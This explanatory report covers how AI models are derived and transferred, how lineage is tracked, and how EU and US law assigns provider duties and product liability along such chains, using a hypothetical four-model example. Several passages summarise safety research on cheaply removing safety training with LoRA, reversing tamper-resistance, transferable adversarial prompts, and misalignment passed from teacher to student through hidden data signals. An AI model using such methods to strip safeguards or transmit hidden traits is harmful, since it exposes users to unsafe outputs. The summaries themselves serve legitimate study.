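# Tracking provenance and liability through chains of AI model derivatives and transfers

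## Model derivatives, transfers and the questions a record must answer

Many AI developers change a model that somebody else trained and pass the result on, and the recipients often do the same. A model made from one or more earlier models is a derivative. The model it starts from is its base model, and the network of links between parent and child models is its lineage. Provenance is a wider term for the evidence of a model's origin, lineage and later handling.

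In March 2026, Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. A Cursor employee then said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5, even though it hadn't disclosed that it was the base model. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

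### How one model is made from another

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and change the model. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in grids called matrices. Methods of making a derivative differ mainly in what they do to the weights.

Fine-tuning starts with a copy of all the parent's weights and continues training them on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This can change any weight, though usually not by much, and the architecture (the number and arrangement of the weights) normally stays the same. The child is a complete model that runs without its parent, and its file may contain no reference to the parent.

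An adapter gets a similar effect with far fewer new numbers. The common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here W₀ is one of the parent's matrices, B and A are two thin matrices learned in training, r is the dimension they share (the rank), and α sets the size of the change. A 4,096 × 4,096 W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds about 65,500. A developer can publish the adapter alone, in a file that contains none of the parent's weights but does nothing useful without them. The developer can also add BA to W₀ permanently, which makes the result look like an ordinary fine-tune.

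Quantisation stores the same weights less precisely, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each weight is rounded to one of sixteen levels. Quantisation normally teaches the model nothing new, but the rounding changes almost every number, and nobody can recover the exact originals from the rounded copy.

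Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually with little or no further training. The simplest method is a weighted average, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' full sets of weights and λ is the share taken from the first. Another method subtracts a common base from each fine-tuned model and adds the differences back to the base in chosen amounts. Both methods need parent models with weights of the same shape, and they tend to work only when the parents descend from the same base. The merged file blends the weights of all the parents, so it contains no intact copy of any of them.

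In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This transfers behaviour without copying weights, so the developer only needs to be able to query the teacher. A student can therefore descend from a model whose weights never left its owner's servers.

### From family tree to graph

A merged model has more than one parent, so model lineage is not always a tree. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped model families on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, using four kinds of link: fine-tune, adapter, quantisation and merge. Families without merges were trees, including a family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations.

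A merge breaks the pattern because it joins branches that had split. The child has two or more parents, and there may be several routes from it back to the same ancestor. The result is a directed acyclic graph. It is directed because each link runs from parent to child, and acyclic because a model can come only from models that already exist, so no path can return to where it began. Apparent exceptions disappear when each version counts as a separate model. For example, a developer who blends a fine-tune back into its base has made a third model with two parents, one of which is also its grandparent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) separates versions in this way by defining each node as a model at a specific point in its training. Each link carries details such as the type of change, the training data and the settings used.

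In practice, it matters which of two related models is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives two reasons. First, checking compliance with a base model's licence means tracing all its descendants, not only its direct children. Second, knowing only that two models are related isn't enough to locate a risk. If they share a flaw and one is the parent, the parent's other children need checking too.

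Horwitz and colleagues define a link as a transformation of weights, so a distilled student model trained from scratch on another model's outputs would appear in their graph as unrelated to that model. A record that aims to cover all derivatives needs a separate kind of link for distillation, and somebody has to declare that link because the two models have no shared weights to compare.

### How models change hands

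A transfer occurs when one party passes a model, or rights or access to it, to another. Unlike derivation, a transfer need not create a new model. The two usually alternate along a chain.

Open release lets anyone download a model's weights. This is irreversible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because a hosting site can remove its own copy but not the copies people have stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a later fix. A licensed download also provides the weights, but under conditions. Meta's Llama models, which people often describe as open source, have come with restrictive licence terms.

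The best-known leak also involved the first Llama. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers case by case, under a non-commercial licence, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. A leaked copy works as well as a licensed one but comes with no paperwork. Outright theft seems to be rarer, or better hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

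With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines and customers send requests there. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so a customer can commission a derivative without ever holding a copy of it. The host can also change the model without changing its name. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes using lineage tests to check, among other things, that updates still descend from the base originally reported.

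Resale adds parties who did little or none of the development. Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks and then sold the result to its own customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of such intermediaries, who quantise, fine-tune and repackage the major base models. Many users get their models directly from these repackagers. The lmstudio-community account mainly posts quantised copies of other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, it had the largest share of Hugging Face downloads, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

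The sale of a company may move no files, and examining the model alone would not reveal the sale. If the buyer purchases the shares, the same company still holds the weights but has new owners. If the buyer purchases the assets, a different company acquires whatever copies, contracts and rights the agreement lists, and perhaps few of the old company's liabilities.

### What descendants inherit and what they lose

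Some flaws pass visibly from a model to its derivatives. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They traced these models to 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, some of which kept the unsafe file format. The true number of derivatives is probably higher than 419, because the count relies on uploaders to tag the parent model themselves. A flag is a warning, not proof of an attack, and the danger depends on how a developer loads the file.

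Other inherited weaknesses are in the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on adversarial prompts, which are inputs crafted to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised against a pretrained model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts optimised against unrelated models did. Knowing a model's ancestry can also help defenders. A method by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) for finding backdoors uses the base model's weights and performs worse without them.

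Safeguards, by contrast, often do not carry over when a model is modified or transferred. People remove some on purpose. One experiment summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with LoRA for under $200 of computing. Methods exist for making open models resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that reversed them with fewer than 100 training examples.

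The accidental losses matter more for ordinary commerce. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and that the choice of harmless examples affects how much. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while a medical counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, did so for 61.2%. Another medical fine-tune reached only 4.8%, so the training recipe matters a great deal. Interpreting the comparison also depends on lineage, since it shows a loss of safety only if UltraMedical was tuned from the Instruct version. A model tuned from the raw pretrained weights would have had few refusals to lose.

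Safety results also differ among medical fine-tunes. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent safety improvement in UltraMedical and a decline in three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. Knowing that a model is a medical fine-tune of a safe parent doesn't predict its safety score, but it is a good reason to test the model again.

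Merges are harder to reason about. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged tuned models with their own base models in varying proportions. Scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The paper argues from this that the base is a "safety floor" below which such a merge cannot sink. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for so strong a claim, and the argument does not cover merges of two different fine-tunes. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that those merges may produce unsafe behaviour that none of the parents showed, which testing each parent separately would miss.

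Researchers disagree about whether distillation passes on hidden traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, had a misaligned teacher write only number sequences, filtered out numbers with sinister associations, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. In related tests with animal preferences, traits passed only between models with the same or a closely matched base. If that holds generally, a buyer would want to know the ancestry of both teacher and student. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA. In their experiments with preferences in open-weight models, it vanished under full fine-tuning and usually faded when the instructions at test time differed from those in training. They could not examine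 OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not publish its procedure. The behaviour that developers intend to copy is therefore a safer reason to record distillation than these hidden signals are.

### Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood

A hypothetical chain of model derivatives and transfers shows most of these difficulties together. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps used in training.

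| Model | Parents | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | None | Open base model, trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Birch | Alder | Medical fine-tune, using 2×10²² FLOP |
| Cedar | Alder | Fine-tune by an anonymous developer |
| Dogwood | Birch and Cedar | Merge, then quantisation, then sale inside a clinic's software |

Making Birch took one three-hundredth of the compute used to make Alder. Dogwood descends from Alder through both Birch and Cedar. Dogwood gives dangerous dosing advice when used at the clinic.

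The cause could lie at almost any step. Alder may have had a flaw that both children inherited, or Birch's medical training may have weakened Alder's caution about doses. Cedar's developer may have made any kind of change. Birch and Cedar may also each have answered safely until the merge or the rounding caused the problem.

### Five questions

After an incident like this, people tend to ask "whose model is it?" That combines five separate questions, and even a perfect lineage graph would answer only one of them.

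1. What does the model descend from? This is a fact about files and training runs. It stays the same whatever anyone has signed, and a person with access to the weights may be able to test it even if everybody in the chain lies.

2. Who made each change? Weights do not identify their maker. An investigator might prove beyond doubt that Cedar comes from Alder and never learn who trained it. The merging, quantising and selling of Dogwood could likewise be the work of one firm or of three.

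3. Who holds which rights? The answer comes from licences, contracts and intellectual property law. Composer 2 had a valid licence and an undisclosed parent; a model with a carefully documented parent can equally well breach that parent's licence. Rights can also move when a company changes hands, with no change to any model.

4. Who owes regulatory duties? Legislators attach duties to roles and thresholds. The EU AI Act, for instance, puts many of them on the provider, broadly the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Knowledge does not always sit with the duty. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that downstream modifiers, who change a model that someone else developed, may know too little about it to judge the risks they add, while the original developer cannot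 foresee every change.

5. Who pays for harm? Courts look at such things as fault, defects and causation, and contracts and insurance then move the bill around. A party can meet all its regulatory duties and still have to pay. An injured patient would probably start with the clinic or the software seller, since those are the parties the patient can find. The seller would then want to recover the money from someone further up, and on one side of Dogwood's family the next party up is an anonymous account.

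## When changing a model makes the modifier its legal provider

The EU AI Act puts its main duties for a model on the provider, so anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model and passes it on needs to know whether they have become the provider of a new model. The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the finished applications. For general-purpose models, the answer depends mostly on how much computing the change took. For high-risk systems, which Article 25 covers, it depends largely on the system's intended purpose, and a modifier can become the provider without training anything.

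### The one-third test

According to a recital of the Act, people can turn general-purpose models into new models by modifying them, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides a test. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

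The test applies only to general-purpose models. A model normally counts as one if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Alder, trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP, is well above that threshold. However, a large model doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech, and a small model counts if it is unusually versatile.

The modifier also has to be someone other than the original provider. The guidelines treat anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Alder's developer could train it with another 6×10²⁴ FLOP without legally creating a new model, but an outsider who did the same work would become a provider. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's interface, it is less clear whether the customer or the host is the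 modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

An outside modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

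If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) for one with systemic risk.

The guidelines call the one-third compute threshold "indicative", and it is unclear whether a change below it could also make the modifier a provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, treats compute as one possible trigger among several, which fits the guidelines' wording. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, by contrast, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with crossing the threshold. A company planning a change that uses little compute but has a large effect on the model should probably not rely on the FAQ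 alone.

The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If a modifier retrains the whole model, P is the same for both parties and cancels out. The modifier then crosses the line by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Suppose Alder has 70 billion weights. Its developer would have trained it on about 14 trillion tokens, so an outsider would need nearly 5 trillion more to become a provider. Birch's medical training would have used about 48 billion.

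### Duties that follow

A modifier over the threshold has the duties of a model provider, mostly limited to the change it made. It must document the modification for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, both limited to the data used in the modification. A modifier outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. If the modifier releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no charge, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

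If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider takes on additional duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The guidelines explicitly limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but do not state such a limit for these additional duties.

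A modifier can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one, because the compute used to train the original model counts towards the total. Adding more than 4×10²⁴ FLOP to Alder would take it past the 10²⁵ threshold.

### Working the numbers for Alder

A third of Alder's training compute is 2×10²⁴ FLOP. If Alder's compute is unknown, the threshold drops to about 3.3×10²².

| Change to Alder | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Alder's compute | Over the threshold if Alder's compute is known? | Over the threshold if it is unknown? |
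|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, the medical fine-tune | 2×10²² | 0.3% | No | No |
| A larger fine-tune | 5×10²² | 0.8% | No | Yes |
| One of ten successive changes | 2.4×10²³ | 4% | No | Yes |
| All ten changes added together | 2.4×10²⁴ | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging two 70-billion-weight models | About 2×10¹¹ | Almost zero | No | No |

Birch is a typical case, and its maker has no duties as a model provider, even if the medical training weakened Alder's caution about doses. The amount of compute used does not measure how much of that caution remains. Deliberately removing safeguards can cost even less than training like Birch's, as the Llama 2-Chat experiment showed.

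The Commission set the threshold so high on the grounds that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. That division of responsibility is defensible for systemic-risk models, whose providers must assess such risks anyway. But Alder is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer has no such duty. If someone removes Alder's safeguards using little compute, the model rules require neither that person nor the developer to assess the result.

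The fine-tune of 5×10²² FLOP, by contrast, adds less than 1% to Alder's training compute, yet its maker could become a provider because Alder's developer did not disclose that compute. The fallback threshold is sixty times lower than the one that would apply if the compute were known. The FAQ lists computational resources in the documentation for authorities but not in the documentation for downstream companies, and the developer of a free open model may not have to produce either. The modifier's best defence is to estimate Alder's training compute. The number of weights is easy to read from the model's files, so the formula above works if the developer has published the number of training tokens.

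The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. If Alder's 6×10²⁴ were such an estimate, the true threshold could be anywhere between 1.4×10²⁴ and 2.6×10²⁴. This makes no difference to Birch, but it would matter for a change close to the threshold.

With the ten successive changes, it is hard to decide what counts as one modification. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not settle whether a single modifier's changes add up over time. If they do, the modifier becomes a provider at the ninth change, when the total reaches 2.16×10²⁴. Otherwise, a company can avoid the duties by splitting one large training run into several releases. Adding up the changes seems the better reading, since the Commission already treats everything an original provider does to its model as a single lifecycle.

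The case is harder if ten companies each make one change in turn. None of them has done much, so it would be odd to make the tenth responsible for the work of the other nine. But the final model has had 40% more training than Alder, and nobody is the legal provider of any of that added training. It is also unclear whether the "original model" is Alder or the ninth company's version. The tenth company couldn't do the calculation without a record of the earlier changes.

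The compute threshold is close to meaningless as a test for merges, because averaging two models of this size uses about one ten-trillionth of the threshold. Yet merged models may behave in ways that neither parent did. One remedy would be to count the compute used to train the second parent, since the merge adds the results of that training to the first.

The guidelines also require a developer estimating whether a merged model passes 10²⁵ FLOP to include the compute that trained the combined weights. Dogwood's parents, Birch and Cedar, both came from Alder, so each parent's total includes Alder's 6×10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the two totals gives more than 1.2×10²⁵, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. Counting Alder once gives little more than 6×10²⁴, provided that Cedar was a small fine-tune. The lower figure must be the sensible one because Alder was trained only once, but a person who didn't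 know that Birch and Cedar both came from Alder would have no reason to choose it.

Distillation can also transfer a lot of ability from one model to another with little compute that the developer has to count. The developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, but must count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible.

Compute is still a useful test because developers can estimate it before they start, and it gives most small modifiers a quick and reliable answer. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy and describes the modifier criterion as primarily forward-looking, because few modifications currently meet it. Cursor's Composer 2 may meet it. The base model reportedly accounted for a quarter of the pretraining. If that refers to compute, and the rest was Cursor's own training, the modification took about three times as much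 compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. But outsiders could not have applied the test at launch without knowing the base model.

### Article 25 and high-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if it is for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or critical infrastructure. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

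The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of such a system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

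According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a modification is substantial only if it was not foreseen or planned for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). It must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, although general EU product guidance allows the provider to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

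One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then feeds in performance reviews, uses the tool to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether regular retraining on recent applications, or changing the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu, would also count. That depends largely on how broadly the vendor defined the original assessment, so vendors can influence in advance who will have to pay for a new one.

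A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a model's purpose, even if it doesn't change the model itself. For example, a company becomes one when it connects a general-purpose chatbot to a tool for ranking CVs. It is unclear whether the same applies if its HR staff only use the chatbot to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

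The rule also works poorly when systems depend on one another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A routine update to the first system, within its vendor's declared plan, would probably not be a substantial modification. Yet it could push the other two outside the conditions in which their vendors validated them, so the overall risk may change even though no system has been substantially modified.

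Dogwood's seller would be a provider even without Article 25, because it sells the clinic software under its own name. Article 25 would matter if the clinic had instead bought a general assistant and turned it into a dosing tool. The clinic could then be the provider of a high-risk system, if the tool counted as a medical device that needed third-party assessment.

### The 2026 changes and the start of enforcement

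The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the one-third test in place. In the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only the procedure for assessing codes of practice.

Under Article 25, when a new provider takes over a system, the initial provider loses that status for the modified system but has to cooperate with the new provider. The omnibus amended the article to specify that this cooperation includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The initial provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

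The omnibus also added AI models to the supplies for which the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the supplier. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If Dogwood's seller merged Birch and Cedar itself, it might need agreements with the makers of both, but Cedar's maker is anonymous.

These rules do not apply yet, because the omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

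Guidance is still developing too. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises draft Commission guidelines under which terms of service that ban all high-risk uses would not be enough if the provider's marketing or examples made those uses foreseeable. The law firm expected separate guidelines on responsibility along the value chain in the second or third quarter of 2026. Schnurr recommends that such guidance list which changes count as substantial and which do not, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

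The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the AI Office had opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies building on general-purpose models to report those models' providers. The channel could help Dogwood's seller complain about Alder's developer, but it isn't designed for developers who want to report an undeclared derivative.

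Enforcement so far offers little information about modifiers. No published decision appears to have applied the one-third test, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Regulating upstream or downstream

The EU could have drawn the line elsewhere, or left modifiers out altogether. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches.

Regulators could impose duties directly on downstream modifiers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. This closes the loophole in which a modifier undoes the safety work that the law required of the original developer. The main objection is practical. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and are growing in number. Many know too little about the underlying model to test it well, and compliance costs fall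 hardest on small firms. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties to modifiers who can raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Regulators could instead require upstream developers to guard against harmful modifications, for example by building in safeguards or restricting what customers can change. There are far fewer upstream developers than modifiers, and they generally have more resources. But their safeguards will miss some harmful modifications, and the regulator may then have no power over whoever made them. Developers might also restrict harmless modifications.

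The lightest approach is to issue voluntary guidance for modifiers, or clarify how tort law (under which injured people sue for compensation) applies to them, without adding new regulation. This keeps the regulatory regime small but may not be enough, because guidance is not binding and lawsuits normally come after the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, some duties on upstream developers whenever legislators regulate them, and targeted downstream rules held in reserve. This seems reasonable for hosted models, where the developer can inspect and refuse a fine-tuning request, but it is less convincing for open weights. Once Alder is public, its developer cannot restrict what others do to it, and tamper-resistant training offers little protection so far. If cheap modifications of open models turn out to be a serious source of harm, upstream duties will mostly have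 to take effect before release, and the case for some downstream regulation becomes stronger.

### How US states define derivatives

California's legislature passed a detailed rule on derivatives in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer's duty of reasonable care would have extended to derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tunes below a set limit. A fine-tune that used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million would have counted as a new covered model, and its maker would have taken on the developer's duties.

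SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care that people could, as far as technically feasible, trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to them. This was close to a legal duty to maintain provenance. Newsom objected, among other things, that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

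California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and largely leaves downstream modifiers alone. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified version of their own model.

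The same change can have different legal results under the three compute rules. If a base model was trained with 2×10²⁶ operations and an outside developer used 4×10²⁵ operations and $15 million to fine-tune it, the fine-tuner would have become the responsible developer under SB 1047. The fine-tuner normally would not be a provider under the EU test, where the threshold is about 6.7×10²⁵ operations, and is not a frontier developer under SB 53. Alder and its descendants are too small to fall under either California law.

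New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Some other state laws define a substantial change without reference to compute. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, treated a change as substantial if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish information about their training data. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as a developer, and fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance is a substantial modification. Birch's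 maker is far below the thresholds in the EU guidelines and SB 53, but it would probably have to publish this information if it offered Birch to the public in California.

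## Who pays when a derived model causes harm

A fine under the AI Act goes to public funds, so the patient injured by Dogwood's dosing advice has to bring a claim against someone to get compensation. In the EU, the patient would rely mainly on product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. In the US, the claim would fall mostly under state common law, the rules judges have built up case by case.

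The patient can usually recover damages from the software seller without knowing anything about Dogwood's lineage. That lineage then determines who ultimately bears the cost. If the seller is bankrupt, the lineage can also determine whether the patient receives anything.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether those rules covered software. Article 4 of the new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, the provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

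The status of bare model weights is less clear. The recitals mention AI systems but not models, and they exclude information, such as the content of e-books or "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a file of weights is only information, but this seems weak because the weights determine what the software does. The argument also matters less once somebody has built the model into a product, because a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible".

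Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, among other things. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling doctors to check every answer would do little to protect the seller of a dosing tool from liability.

Article 6 limits the losses that a person can claim for:

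- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the clinic couldn't use it to recover lost income. Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. A job applicant rejected by a biased model would need to claim under a different law.

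### Makers, component makers and modifiers

Article 8 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of any component that made the product defective. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts as a manufacturer. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. That might include the representative that the AI Act requires a foreign model provider to appoint.

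Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer of that product under Article 8(2). If product safety law sets a threshold for what counts as a substantial modification of that product, courts use it. Otherwise, under Article 4(18), the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The one-third compute rule does not determine whether a modification is substantial here.

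Birch's developer could be a manufacturer for liability purposes because its fine-tuning turned a general model into a medical one and may have made the answers about doses less cautious. It could be one without being a provider under the AI Act, because the fine-tuning took little compute. Even if Alder's risk assessment covered medical fine-tuning, Birch's developer might still count as a manufacturer because it developed a new product.

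Open licences make it unclear which modifications are within a manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and most open licences expressly allow modification. Read literally, the article would put every fine-tuner's work within the control of Alder's developer, which could then be liable under Article 11(2) for defects that strangers introduced. Under the recitals, merely failing to prohibit an added component does not count as consent to it, but no similar passage covers modifications. Courts would do better to distinguish a general permission from approval of a particular change. Until they rule on the question, a company that releases models commercially under an open licence has some reason to worry about this liability.

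### Free and open-source software

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. The exclusion does not cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

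A company can supply something free of charge in the course of its business, so a price of zero doesn't settle whether the exemption applies. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tentatively concludes that a free tool on a company's website would fall outside the exemption. The same might be true of weights that a large developer gives away to attract customers to its paid hosting.

The recitals describe free and open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. A model with public weights but secret training code may not fit that description, and a model whose licence bans certain uses fits it even less well.

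The exemption protects the original author but not a company that builds the software into a commercial product. If Cedar is a hobby project, its developer owes nothing under the directive, but the company selling Dogwood is liable for any defect that came from Cedar.

### Joint liability and recourse

If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, a right called recourse (Article 14). A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the injured person, though the injured person's own carelessness can.

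Under Article 15, contracts cannot limit these rights. A licence disclaimer might affect a dispute between Birch's developer and the seller, but it does not affect the patient's claim.

Under a special rule for small software firms, a company that builds such a firm's software into its product can waive by contract its right of recourse against the firm. If Dogwood's seller had agreed to this with Birch's developer, the seller could not pass the cost of a defect in Birch on to the developer, but the patient could still sue the developer directly.

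### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be hard for a patient who has seen only a dose on a screen, so Articles 9 and 10 shift some of the difficulty to the defendant.

First, the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

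Once the patient proves a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. One example of such difficulty in the recitals is having to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

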